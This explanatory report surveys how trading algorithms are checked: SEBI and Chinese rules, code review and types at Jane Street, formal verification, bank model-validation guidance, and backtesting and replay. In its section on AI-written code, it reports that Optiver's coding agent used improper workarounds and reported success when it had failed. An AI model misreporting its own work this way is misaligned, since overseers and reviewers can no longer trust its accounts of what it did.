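SEBI divides the algorithms into two classes. A white-box algorithm has disclosed logic, so an investor can check that it does what it is supposed to do. The slicing program could qualify if its provider published the rule, including what happens to unsold shares. A black-box algorithm has undisclosed logic, such as a secret formula for choosing shares. Its provider must also register with SEBI as a research analyst, the category for people who give investors research and recommendations. Registration makes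 the provider accountable to SEBI, but the investor still can't see why the program bought a particular share.

The law firm King Stubb & Kasiva writes in *SEBI's New Regulatory Framework for Retail Algorithmic Trading* that the scheme adds clarity and security but raises costs for brokers and financial technology companies. The case for outside checks is stronger for retail investors than for professional traders, because retail investors have no risk department to examine a program before they use it. The main objection is that an exchange must check many algorithms, when firms struggle to check their own. Investors might also take registration as a sign that a strategy will make money, but a strategy can trade safely and still lose money.

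The scheme was due to take effect on 1 August 2025. In a circular of 30 September, SEBI (2025) said it had moved the date to 1 October after brokers and algorithm vendors asked for more time, and it then extended the timetable again. Exchanges had meanwhile been writing their own standards. Free Press Journal's *Retail Algo Trading Gets Safer, SEBI Sets New Guidelines* describes a notice that BSE, one of India's main exchanges, issued in May 2025.

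### China's reports before trading

China requires program traders, who use computers to generate or place orders automatically, to report details of their accounts, funds, trading and software before they trade, according to Xinhua Silk Road. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) published these national rules for the securities market in May 2024, and they took effect on 8 October that year.

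The Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges then added similar, more detailed rules, which took effect on 7 July 2025, according to Simmons & Simmons' *China's New Regulations on Programme Trading*. *SSE Issues Self-regulatory Rules to Promote Comprehensive Program Trading Oversight* (2025) describes Shanghai's rules, which cover reporting, information systems, high-frequency trading and inspections. Since 12 January 2026 the reporting duty has also applied to investors who trade on the two exchanges through Hong Kong, as Chambers' *Program Trading Reporting by Stock Connect Investors* explains.

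The CSRC was concerned more about the effects of program trading on everyone else than about faulty code. Conventus Law's *China CSRC Issues the Administrative Rules for Program Trading* summarises its concerns that fast traders have advantages over small investors and that many programs may adopt similar strategies, making prices more volatile. Reports from every program trader could help the authorities see when strategies are similar, which no single firm's tests would show.

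Futures traders came under similar rules on 9 October 2025, and those already trading had until 8 April 2026 to file their reports. Futures exchanges must verify these reports, focusing on the type of strategy, the highest frequency of orders and cancellations, and the maximum number of cancellations a day for high-frequency traders, according to Conventus Law. These checks would catch a trader who reported sending ten orders a second but sent a thousand. A faulty program could still pass if its trader reported accurately, because the checks would not show how it behaves in situations such as the end of a trading halt.

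For most traders, the burden is having to complete the reporting before they start trading. China's 2024 rules also let exchanges charge high-frequency traders higher fees, according to Zawya's *China publishes rules to regulate computer-driven program trading*. A futures trader who breaks the rules and does not correct the problem when told to can lose the ability to open new positions, because the broker must refuse those orders.

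## Can reviewers understand the code they approve?

No regulator described so far routinely reads a trading program's code before release, so the firm's own staff must do it. They can understand code that colleagues wrote in a readable language and in small changes, but reading it takes skilled people many hours. AI tools now produce code faster than people can read it. A model that learned its behaviour from data may have no rules that a person could read.

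### What a reviewer sees

Developers keep a program's code in a repository, a store that also holds every earlier version. A developer who wants to change the program proposes the change there, and in a code review a colleague reads it before it joins the version that the firm will release. The colleague normally sees a diff, a listing of the lines that differ. The diff for the slicing program's catch-up rule might look like this, with the old line marked by a minus and the new one by a plus:

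```
- next_order = 200
+ next_order = 200 + unsold
```

The change looks harmless because the diff doesn't show the older line that makes it dangerous. That line adds 200 to `unsold` after every minute without a sale, including minutes when trading is halted. A reviewer will find the fault only by reading the rest of the program and working out how large `unsold` can get.

Repositories can block code that nobody has reviewed. GitHub, a widely used host for repositories, lets a firm require a chosen number of approvals for each change and name owners who must approve any change to particular files, according to its *Managing a branch protection rule*. A broker could make a risk manager the owner of the file that holds the order limits. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a firm can also have an approval lapse if the developer alters the change afterwards.

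If a firm turns on these optional settings, its repository holds the details that RTS 6 requires it to record for a material change, but those records can't show whether the approver understood the code.

Two changes that are each correct can also cause an error when combined. Suppose one developer rewrites the slicing program to count in lots of 100 shares, while another adds a cap of 600 to each order, intending 600 shares. Each change looks sensible to its reviewer, but once the developers merge them, the cap allows 600 lots, or 60,000 shares.

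An engineer at the trading firm Jane Street said in a talk that most review tools leave people to trust that merges are fine. The firm built its own tool, Iron, which stores the content each reviewer has read and shows them whatever differs from it after a merge. The result can be a diff of two diffs, which is so hard to read that reviewers sometimes give up and review the whole change again.

### Why Jane Street's partners read the code

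Jane Street trades with its own money. *Caml trading* (2008), by Minsky and Weeks, two of the firm's programmers, reports that several partners read almost every line of code that went into the core trading systems, though some had little training in programming. The firm considered this worth the effort because a program that trades quickly can repeat a mistake many times before anyone stops it. Senior traders had committed to this reading early in the firm's history, according to Minsky's *OCaml for the Masses* (2011).

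A partner who reads the slicing program may know things that its developer does not. A partner who has traded through a halt, for example, is likely to ask what happens when the market reopens. Partners also have the standing to stop the release.

The need for readable code shaped the firm's choice of programming language. Its first core systems were Excel spreadsheets with custom code in VBA, Excel's built-in language. In 2003 it began to rewrite them in Java but later abandoned the attempt, partly because the Java code was harder to read. Java lets one piece of code inherit behaviour from another and override parts of it, so readers struggled to work out which version a given line would run.

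In 2005 the firm started again in OCaml, a language whose programs tend to be short. Programmers had a prototype in three months, and it was trading three months later. Minsky and Weeks valued brevity because people skim repeated code and miss the errors in it.

By 2011 Jane Street had nearly two million lines of OCaml, up from hundreds of thousands in 2008 and far more than a few partners could read closely. The firm therefore reserved its strictest review for code that helps carry an order to market. Under the rules in Jane Street's *Scrutinizing your code in style*, a colleague called a seconder must believe in each new feature enough to defend it to others. Three assigned reviewers, who may include the seconder, then cover each file. If the firm moves a file into a stricter category, the reviewers reread it from scratch.

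At first, Jane Street did not review its other code. It later decided this was a mistake, because unreviewed code often became a mess that someone had to clean up. Tools that only display information to traders now get a lighter review. That is a reasonable way to save effort, though a wrong number on such a display may lead a trader to sell shares.

Other habits make code easier to read. Jane Street's *Ironing out your development style* recommends changes small enough for one person to hold in their head, with tests that demonstrate what the code does. None of these accounts reports how many faults reviewers found or missed, so they are better evidence of the firm's practices than of how well those practices work.

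### What a type checker can reject

A type is a category of value, such as a whole number, a date or an order. A compiler translates code into a form the computer can run. In a statically typed language, it also rejects any program that gives an operation the wrong type of value, so a program with this error never reaches the market.

Minsky and Weeks wrote that the main purpose of code review is to put together an "informal proof" that the code does the right thing. They tried to move as much of that proof as possible into types, which the compiler checks every time. One of their maxims was "make illegal states unrepresentable".

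Consider a rule that a program must never resend an order that has already sold. A simple design in OCaml uses one type for all orders and adds a label for each order's state:

```
type state = New | Live | Filled
type order = { shares : int; state : state }

val send : order -> order
```

The last line declares a function called `send`, which takes an order and returns an order. It accepts any order, including a filled one. Developers have to remember to check the label each time they use `send`, and reviewers have to check that they did. A safer design gives each state its own type:

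```
type new_order    = { shares : int }
type live_order   = { shares : int; venue_id : string }
type filled_order = { shares : int; price : float }

val send    : new_order -> live_order
val on_fill : live_order -> fill -> filled_order
```

Now `send` accepts only a new order and returns a live one. When the venue sends a `fill`, the message confirming a sale, `on_fill` turns the live order into a filled one. If a developer passes a filled order to `send`, the program won't compile, so reviewers no longer have to look for that mistake. Minsky's 2011 article uses the same technique to ensure that a network connection has a session number only while it is open.

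These types would not stop the program from sending the same new order twice, because the original `new_order` value may still be in memory after the first send. To prevent this, the developers would need another safeguard, such as a record of orders already sent or a language that limits how often a program may use a value.

Types also don't ensure that a quantity is sensible. The compiler accepts both 200 and 24,000 because they are whole numbers, so the uncapped catch-up rule would pass. The developers could define a type called `slice` that only one function can create, and make that function reject any size above 600. The compiler would then reject any code that tried to bypass the function, and reviewers could concentrate on a few lines.

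The compiler can also point out cases that a developer forgot. If the market's state is either `Open` or `Halted`, OCaml warns about code that handles only `Open`. The developer then has to decide what the program does in a halt, but could still choose to let the backlog grow.

Minsky acknowledged that OCaml's type system is "helpless against many bugs". OCaml's compiler also did little to speed up code, so programmers sometimes duplicated code or avoided clearer designs to make programs faster, which worked against the readability the partners wanted.

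Jane Street's experience is weak evidence that types alone made its systems safer, because the firm changed its language and rewrote its systems at the same time. It also found that OCaml attracted better applicants, and Minsky and Weeks wanted more people to use the language. The narrower claim that the compiler rejects a filled order passed to `send` is well supported, because anyone can check it.

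### Proving a property for every input

Tests cover only a sample of inputs. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program, or a precise model of it, has a stated property on every possible input. Software checks the steps of the proof and can often find some of those steps itself.

Someone must first state the property. Suppose the broker wants to prove that the corrected slicing program never sends an order above 600 shares and never sells more than the fund asked. Let *R* be the number of shares left to sell and *b* the backlog. Each minute, the program sends an order of this size:

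q = min(600, 200 + b, R)

The first property holds because the smallest of three numbers can't be larger than 600, whatever the backlog. For the second, suppose the order sells *f* shares. An order can't sell more than its own size, so *f* is at most *q*, and *q* is at most *R*. The number of shares left, *R* − *f*, is therefore at least zero. Since *R* starts at 100,000 and no step can take it below zero, the program can't oversell, however many steps it takes. The proof covers every sequence of prices and trading halts without anyone having to list them.

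The proof is only as useful as the property it proves. The uncapped program, which sends min(200 + b, R), also never sells more than the fund asked. The broker could have a valid proof of that and still send an order for 24,000 shares after a halt if nobody had thought to require a maximum order size.

The proof also depends on assumptions about the market, such as that the program knows how many shares it has sold before it sends the next order. Suppose the fund has 200 shares left to sell. The program sends an order for 200, waits a minute, asks the venue to cancel it and sends another order for 200. If the first 200 had already sold and the venue's message saying so was late, the fund may sell 400 shares instead of 200. The broker can fix this by making the program wait until the venue confirms the cancellation, but only if someone notices the assumption.

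*Formal Verification of Financial Algorithms* (2017), by Grant Passmore and Denis Ignatovich, is about applying such proofs to finance. The two developed a verification system called Imandra at their company, Aesthetic Integration. An abstract in *Grant Olney Passmore on Formal Verification of Financial Algorithms* describes a focus on the rules that exchanges and dark pools (private venues that hide their orders) use to match buyers with sellers. These rules suit the method because they are fairly easy to state exactly. For example, the best price trades first, and if prices tie, the earliest order goes first.

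Trading algorithms are harder to specify. According to *Financial Compliance with Automated Reasoning*, an account of Imandra on OCaml's website, firms typically described their algorithms in informal PDF documents that were prone to ambiguity. Having to write an exact specification might lead a firm to notice the question about unsold shares before it proved anything.

The firm must then show that its model matches the live system. *Transparent Order Priority and Pricing*, a white paper on trading venues by Ignatovich and Passmore, has separate sections on writing a precise specification and connecting it with production. A proof about the model would not have covered an installation mistake like Knight Capital's, in which a reused setting started abandoned code.

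In *Creating Safe and Fair Markets* (2015), Ignatovich and Passmore called formal verification "the only viable solution" for reasoning exhaustively about complex algorithms. They were selling a verification product, but they were right that testing a sample of cases can't be exhaustive. Their company, Aesthetic Integration, also complained to regulators that none of them had precisely defined "sufficient testing", whereas aviation authorities set exact requirements for critical software. RTS 6 also sets aims for testing without defining how much is enough.

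The method is less suited to flash crashes, one of the problems its promoters raised. Passmore's 2017 slides attribute these crashes, such as the one in May 2010, to the way trading algorithms depend on one another. A proof about one broker's program does not cover other firms' programs unless the model includes them, and the broker can't see their code.

The main obstacle to formal verification has been the amount of work it takes. In a 2026 post, Jane Street cited seL4, the small core of an operating system, whose developers spent 25 person-years verifying 8,700 lines of code. Each line needed about 23 lines of proof. At that rate, verifying a 10,000-line trading program would take one person about 29 years, and the desk might want to change the program next month. For this reason, Jane Street had avoided full formal verification for 25 years, except in special cases such as hardware design.

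### When AI writes the code

Jane Street's post announced that the firm was now building a formal methods team. AI models can do much of the routine work of writing a proof, though people still have to guide them through complex ones. The firm also saw a greater need for proofs. It found that coding agents, AI tools that write and test code with little supervision, often produced overcomplicated code with odd bugs. They also broke rules that the rest of the code relied on. People therefore spent a lot of time checking the agents' work. The post was also a job advertisement and reported no results from the new team.

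The best measurements of the extra reviewing come from outside finance. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 changes proposed by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling completed changes per engineer within a year.

By the end, the company attributed about 90% of changes to AI. The number of changes had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them had risen to only 1.5 times. Review changed as follows:

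| Share of proposed changes | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed the change | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |

In the earlier period, about 11% of changes had no human reviewer. By the end, there were 3.1 times as many changes and about 32% had no human reviewer, so the number of changes without one had grown roughly ninefold. In both periods, a person approved about half of all changes without commenting. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the record doesn't show which.

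The company did not see a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the lost human review may have been adding little, or these measures may be too coarse to show a decline. The measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain, as He and colleagues caution.

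The second explanation matters more for trading. Reversals reflect only the faults that someone noticed, and the uncapped rule could run for months without causing trouble, until an exchange halted trading in the wrong company's shares. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI and let its developers choose when to adopt the tools, so its results can't show how often AI-written code would fail at a broker.

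Article 5(2) of RTS 6 does not require the person who authorises a release to have read the code. A trading firm in the EU could therefore come to approve thousands of lines that only AI tools had written and reviewed, without breaking the rule.

In *Engineering the Agentic SDLC*, Optiver, another trading firm, describes having an agent write the software that logs in to a new exchange and keeps the connection open. Early attempts got about halfway. The agent filled gaps with workarounds that should never have passed review, and it reported success when it had failed. Optiver therefore stopped relying on the agent's own judgement. It tested the software against messages recorded from real exchanges and added automatic checks that the agent had to pass before starting each new phase of work.

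Optiver reports that engineers' effort fell by 85% and that about 90% of the output was ready for review, but it does not explain how it measured either figure. Code that is ready for review may still be wrong. The firm's reviewers now focus more on architecture and design decisions, so it relies more on tests to find detailed errors. Tests built from recorded messages may miss anything the exchange did not do while Optiver was recording.

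Jane Street puts more emphasis on reading code. The summary of Minsky's 2026 talk *Now more than ever* describes code review as still crucial for code quality and for people's understanding of the code. The firm also finds types more useful than before, because an agent gets an immediate error message when it breaks a rule that the types express. Some languages let programmers bypass the type checker, but a firm can ban this in most of its code.

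### Why nobody can review a learned model this way

Trading firms also use programs that learn their rules from data. Optiver describes models that learn from an exchange's order book, its running list of open orders, because the structure in that data is hard to capture in handwritten rules. The same difficulty makes such models hard to review.

Reviewers can understand some formulas that a computer learns from data. Suppose the broker uses past data to find the best formula for the size of each order and gets 200 + 0.1 × *b*, where *b* is the backlog. Here 0.1 is a weight, a value that the computer learned from the data. A reviewer can work out that a backlog of 24,000 shares would produce an order for 2,600, and can object to an order of that size.

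Suppose the broker replaces the formula with a neural network that has a million weights. The network multiplies inputs such as the price and the backlog by some of these weights, combines the results, and repeats this through many layers to produce an order size. The code may be short, and a reviewer could check that the arithmetic is correct, but would find no line that sets out what happens after a trading halt. That behaviour depends on many weights together, and each weight also affects what the program does at other times.

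If the broker retrains the network on newer data, the diff may show a million changed numbers. The type checker will accept them all, since each is a valid number. A reviewer can't build an informal proof from them, because there is no written reasoning to follow. An AI reviewer that reads code would face the same problem.

People can still review what surrounds the network, such as whether the training data included trading halts and what result the training rewarded. They can also add a written rule after the network that caps each order at 600 shares or the number left to sell, whichever is smaller. The proof that no order exceeds 600 shares then holds for any set of weights. It doesn't show whether selling 600 shares at that moment is a good idea, so the firm has to rely on tests of the network's behaviour and on validation by people who did not build the network.

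## Who inside the firm checks the developers' case?

In validation, people other than the developers assess whether a model does what its developers claim. Banks validate the models they use for lending and measuring risk as well as those in trading programs, and much of the vocabulary comes from American bank supervisors. For fifteen years their main text on the subject was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known as SR 11-7, from the Federal Reserve, which is the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Both texts concern individual models, whereas the yearly validation report under RTS 6 covers how well a whole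 firm meets its duties.

### Effective challenge

In 2011 the agencies asked banks for "effective challenge", meaning criticism by objective, informed people who can find a model's limits and get the model changed. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Suppose the fund's broker belongs to a bank. A trader whose bonus depends on launching the slicing program has little incentive to criticise it. A compliance officer who can't follow the statistics lacks the competence, a weakness the FCA found at some firms in 2025. An analyst whom the head of the desk can ignore lacks the influence. SR 26-2 keeps effective challenge almost unchanged, but calls the three conditions independence, expertise and organisational standing.

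The agencies also warned in 2011 that a model's users may be poor critics of it, because they are less likely to question results that favour them. If a model overstates the cost of selling quickly, the broker's program will sell slowly, and its sales will keep costing less than forecast. The traders will look skilful and have no reason to complain, but the fund will be exposed to a fall in the price for longer.

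### Validating a program that predicts its own impact

Validation has three parts in both versions of the guidance: conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and monitoring. Each looks different on an execution algorithm that predicts its own market impact, which is the movement of the price caused by its own trading. Suppose the broker's developers study past sales and replace the fixed 200 shares a minute with a forecast:

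impact = 10 × √p

Here *p* is the program's percentage of all trading in the company's shares, and impact is in basis points, or hundredths of a per cent. The broker sets the program to keep the impact to 20 basis points, so it sells 4% of the volume traded. If 5,000 shares change hands each minute, it sells 200 of them. At £5 a share, the forecast cost on the whole holding is £1,000.

To check conceptual soundness, validators examine the design, the assumptions and the data. A validator may ask why the formula has a square root and try 5 × *p* instead. Both formulas give a cost of 20 basis points at 4% of trading, but at 16% the square root gives 40 and the straight line gives 80. If nearly all the past sales were close to 4%, the data can't show which formula is right, and the program should not sell much faster than that. The validator should also ask when the broker's traders sold quickly.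 If they did so only on days with plenty of buyers, fast selling will look cheaper in the data than it would be on an ordinary day.

SR 11-7 recommended trying extreme inputs too. During a trading halt, for example, market volume is zero, and a program that falls back on yesterday's average would keep sending 200 shares a minute. SR 26-2 suggests comparing models whose theory is hard to examine with other models. A validator could compare a neural network's forecasts at 4% and 16% with those of the two formulas.

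Outcomes analysis compares forecasts with what happened. SR 11-7 called one form of this back-testing, which is not the same as a trader's backtest of a strategy. The comparison is difficult because prices also move for reasons unrelated to the fund. Suppose this drift is about 100 basis points, up or down, during a typical sale. A single sale that cost 90 basis points is then almost no evidence against a forecast of 20. Averaged over *n* independent sales, the drift shrinks to about 100/√*n*. If the true impact is 30 basis points, the forecast is off by 10, and after 100 sales the average drift is still about 10, enough to hide the error. After 400 sales it is about 5, and the error would probably show. Forty sales on the same falling day are not independent, so the validators may need many more than 400. A new program also has no sales of its own, so the validators have to begin with sales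 that people or older programs made.

Monitoring continues after launch because the market and the data can change while the formula stays the same. If the data supplier starts reporting volume in lots of 100 shares, the program will read 5,000 shares a minute as 50 and sell two shares a minute. By the end of the day the fund will have sold about 1,000 shares instead of 100,000. SR 11-7 told banks to check inputs for this reason and to analyse overrides, cases where people set aside a model's output. If traders keep slowing the program by hand when it sells shares in smaller companies, and those sales go better, the formula is probably wrong for smaller companies.

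### What changed in April 2026

According to its cover letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2011), SR 11-7 applied to every bank the Federal Reserve supervised, in proportion to the bank's size and use of models. The agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and to smaller banks only if they have unusually many models or unusually complex ones.

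They also state that SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it. Supervisors can still act if poor management of models breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice. After a loss on the impact program, an examiner would have to show that the bank had been unsafe, and a missing validation report would not be enough. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, also withdrew the handbook booklet on model risk that its examiners had used.

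In 2011 the agencies wanted banks to review each model at least once a year and to reject any whose faults were too severe to fix. Under SR 26-2, banks now choose how often to review a model and should consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping one that performs badly.

Two of SR 26-2's changes to SR 11-7 are smaller than they look. SR 26-2 puts more weight on the rigour and effectiveness of validation than on how the bank organises its risk staff, but SR 11-7 already described independence as a means to an end and let developers do some of the validation if an independent person critically reviewed their work. SR 26-2 also says an urgent business need may justify using a model before validation is complete, provided the bank considers the model's limitations, tells the people affected and adds controls. SR 11-7 allowed early use too, but its examples were a lack of data and similar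 obstacles. If trading in the company's shares halved overnight, the broker might refit the formula and want to use it that afternoon. It could do so under SR 26-2 with a lower cap on each order and a person comparing costs every hour.

### Which trading algorithms count as models?

SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The 2011 definition did not require complexity, and it included mathematical theories. The new definition excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind its design or use.

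The British definition of a model is wider. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, a model's output need not be a number. Banks should also consider applying the relevant checks to complex rule-based algorithms that are not models but have a material effect on business decisions. SS1/23 took effect on 17 May 2024 and covers UK banks and some investment firms that have approval to calculate their capital requirements with their own models.

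The agencies have not classified the broker's programs, so this table applies their definitions to them:

| Program | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) | SS1/23 (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells 200 shares a minute and adds unsold shares to the next order | Probably not a model | Not a model | Not a model, but may need similar checks if complex and important |
| Predicts its impact with a fitted formula | Model | Model, if the formula is complex enough | Model |
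| Neural network trained on past order books | Model | Model | Model |
| AI agent, built on a language model, that chooses its own trades | Probably a model | Outside the guidance | Probably a model |

The program in the top row is the one that sent an order for 24,000 shares after the halt. Leaving it out of validation is reasonable if validation is meant to test a theory, because the program has none, and code review and simulation are better ways to find its fault. But a bank that assumed a program was low risk because it was not a model would assign its most careful reviewers to the wrong program.

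It can also be hard to tell whether a method counts as a model. The *Statement of Good Practice* (2024) on model risk in trading algorithms is a voluntary statement from the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a British industry body. It counts a method that estimates a share's current price with complex statistics as a model, but not a simple average that gives recent prices more weight. Yet both produce estimates, and someone still had to choose how quickly the weights in the average fall away. The statement is firmer in saying that a firm can't use good controls around a method as grounds for declaring that it is not a model.

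Trading firms outside banking groups are outside the American and British bank guidance altogether, whatever their programs do.

The American agencies left out generative AI (systems that produce content such as text or code) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) because the technology is new and changing fast. In April 2026 the OCC wrote that the agencies planned to issue a request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI "in the near future". They do not appear to have done so by the end of November. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes a separate FDIC request for comments on the agency's technology examinations.

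The OCC has meanwhile written a framework for its own examiners, dated 4 November 2026 in the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. It covers generative and agentic AI in banks' ordinary business, including market activities. In the framework, the OCC (2026) suggests that controls could grow with the consequences of failure, and notes that a simple rules-based agent allowed to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. That is a better guide to the risk of a trading program than whether it contains a theory. The framework is not binding, though, and the law firm Mayer Brown points out in *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that it creates no new supervisory expectations. (The OCC's name for AI follows an executive order of October 2026.)

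### Checking the forecast or checking the limits

A validator with two weeks to spend on the impact program could use them on the formula or on the limits around it. For trading algorithms, FMSB accepts putting the limits first. In one of its examples, a firm with a large market share runs a program that continuously quotes prices. Strong controls keep the prices within bounds, so the firm puts the model in a low risk class and does little to validate its accuracy. In a contrasting example, a firm examines its model's accuracy in depth and builds other models to compare with it, which FMSB thinks may be a disproportionate use of resources.

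The argument has some force, because a trading forecast can usually be compared with the outcome within seconds or hours and developers revise it often, so errors surface quickly. A hard limit, like the SEC's order checks, also works whatever the cause of the error. But FMSB itself acknowledges that many trades can go wrong in a short time and that a backtest may not show how the market will react to a new model.

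That argument is less convincing when a client has handed over an order. Suppose the formula understates the impact, so the program sells 600 shares a minute, or 12% of trading, at an estimated cost of 20 basis points. If the straight-line formula is right, the cost is 60 basis points, and the client loses £3,000 instead of £1,000. A cap of 600 shares an order would not block any of these orders. Across a thousand similar sales, clients lose an extra £2 million. An investor who asks a bank for a price can refuse a bad one, but this client has already delegated the sale and may never learn what a better formula would have saved. For such a program, accuracy deserves more of the two weeks than FMSB's example implies.

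### The price of independence

The PRA wants validators to have no part in developing a model and no stake in its approval. A bank can achieve this with separate reporting lines and incentives, or by having an independent person review the test results. The bank must also make a senior manager accountable for the whole system, including effective challenge. FMSB also wants independent validators, but it lets firms divide the work among several groups and count reviews that other control staff have already done.

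Independent validation of a trading desk's models takes time and skilled staff. If the desk changes its models forty times a year and each validation takes three weeks, it needs nearly three full-time validators. They must know the market well enough to suggest a different formula, and people with that knowledge often already work on the desk. When a new formula is better than the old one, clients keep trading on the worse one until validation is finished. An opinion article in American Banker in June 2026 said that SR 11-7 was designed to fight the risk of using bad models, while the newer SR 26-2 also recognises the risk of not using models.

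Developers have an interest in releasing a program because they may have spent months on it and may be paid according to its results. They are also likely to miss the same problems in testing that they missed in design. The person who chose the square root is likely to test it on the sales that suggested it, where the straight line fits equally well. Someone has to insist on a test at 16% and hold back the release until it is done.

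The person who checks the developers' case need not sit in a separate department. A developer from another desk, whose pay doesn't depend on the launch, could be a better critic than a risk officer who can't follow the formula, so SR 26-2 is right to put rigour first. But rigour is harder for supervisors to check. An examiner can see from an organisation chart whether validators report to the head of the desk, but can judge their rigour only by reading their work. Exceptions that allow urgent releases before validation have a similar weakness, because the people who want an early release are often the ones who describe it as urgent. A bank should at least count how often it uses the exception and how long the late validations take.

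### Does challenge change outcomes?

There is little evidence on how well these internal checks work. In 2011 the agencies sensibly proposed judging validators' influence by a record of cases in which validation led a bank to change a model or its use of one. But neither version of their guidance reports how often this happens, or whether banks with stronger challenge lose less money. FMSB's examples are not evidence of results either, because they were invented to illustrate its advice.

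FMSB recalls that before the 2007–8 financial crisis, banks relied on value-at-risk models, which estimate how much a trading portfolio could lose. Britain's official Turner Review concluded that these models had given "false assurance" while other signs of danger grew. The episode shows that banks can trust a bad model for years, but not whether better validators would have prevented this.

Counting changed models is also an imperfect way to judge validators. If they never change anything, the developers may be excellent or the validators may be timid, and even hundreds of changes may be only minor corrections. A more direct test would be to give validators a copy of a program with a known fault, such as the uncapped catch-up rule, and record how many find it and whether the desk then fixes it. The American agencies did not ask banks to do this in either version of their guidance.

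## What can backtests and simulations show?

Validators and the people who authorise a release rely heavily on tests against market data. The three main kinds are the backtest, the replay and the simulated market. A broker that ran the fund's sale of 100,000 shares through all three could get three different costs, because each is based on a different assumption about the other traders.

### Three ways to test the same program

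A backtest needs only past prices. For the slicing program, the testers take the price at each minute of a past day, assume that the program sold 200 shares at each one, and work out the average price the sale would have fetched. They are assuming that the program could always have traded at the recorded prices and that its own sales would not have moved them. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) points out that simple backtests use the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices. This overstates what a seller who wants to trade at once would receive, because that seller can get only the best buying price.

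A replay needs every order, cancellation and trade that a venue recorded. Software feeds these messages in their original sequence into a copy of the venue's matching rules, which rebuilds the order book moment by moment. The program's orders enter the same book and trade against the recorded ones. The testers learn how many shares each order would have sold and at what price, provided that everyone else would have sent exactly the same messages. (Many people call this a backtest too.)

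In a simulated market, software generates the other traders' orders and can change them in response to those of the program being tested. Testers can therefore study how a market might react to the sale, and they can also stage a trading halt. The results are reliable only to the extent that the artificial traders behave like real ones.

A backtest may be good enough for the fund's ranking program if the fund holds its shares for months, because an error of a few basis points on each trade then matters little. It is a poor test of the slicing program, which is meant to save those few basis points.

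### Why replay hides market impact

Suppose the recorded book shows buyers bidding for 150 shares at £5.00 and for another 300 at £4.99. The slicing program sells 200 shares, 150 at the higher price and 50 at the lower, so the replay charges the fund 50p for using up the best bids. Ten seconds later in the recording, another buyer bids for 400 shares at £5.00. The replay adds that bid to the book, and the next slice sells in full at £5.00, as if the earlier sale had not happened.

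In a real market, that buyer would have seen the best bid disappear and might have offered only £4.99. A penny is 20 basis points of a £5 share, so if buyers stayed a penny lower for the rest of the sale, the fund would lose about £1,000. The replay can't show this loss because it uses the bid the buyer made when the fund was not selling.

The error grows with the speed of the sale. When the sale makes up 16% of trading, the broker's two candidate formulas give a cost of 40 or 80 basis points (£2,000 or £4,000). A replay would count only the recorded bids that each order used up, so a developer who compared speeds in replay would tend to choose one that was too fast. Similarly, Balch and colleagues warn that a program that learns from replayed data may learn to exploit price patterns that would vanish if the market could respond.

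Deciding how large a sale can be before this matters takes judgement. *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026), a study of a program that trades one futures contract, uses a replay that adds the program's trades to the day's volume instead of replacing other traders' trades. The study calls this assumption mild when the program accounts for 4.5% of trading and strained at 6.9%. At 4%, the fund's sale would be just small enough for the assumption to count as mild.

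Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026), in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, fitted a simulated market to two years of data on four American shares to estimate what a tester misses by ignoring a strategy's impact on prices. They ran a strategy that bought or sold when a forecast was strong enough. When its trades had no lasting effect on prices, profit rose each time they raised its position limit, but when its trades did affect prices, profit levelled off or fell beyond a certain size. A tester who ignored impact would therefore have chosen the largest position, where the estimate of profit was least reliable.

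The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Noble and colleagues tuned the market's reaction to match a theoretical curve, so the penalty for large positions partly reflects the curve they chose. They recommend that firms with records of their own large orders use those records instead.

Replay still has the great advantage that all its recorded orders came from real traders on a real day. It can reveal coding errors and, if the day included a halt, the 24,000-share order that the uncapped rule produces. It would show that order selling at lower and lower recorded bids, but it wouldn't show that some buyers might have withdrawn their bids when they saw the order.

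### How closely do simulated markets match real ones?

Early simulated markets used hundreds of simple artificial traders, some of which placed orders almost at random. Balch and colleagues acknowledged that nobody could be sure such a market was realistic. The simulator from Noble and colleagues, which draws each event from frequencies in real data, reproduces ordinary conditions better. Its basic version matched the mix of orders, cancellations and trades and the average size of price movements over five minutes. But it produced too few very large price moves, and every simulated day was much like the average one, which seriously limits its use for testing how a program behaves under stress.

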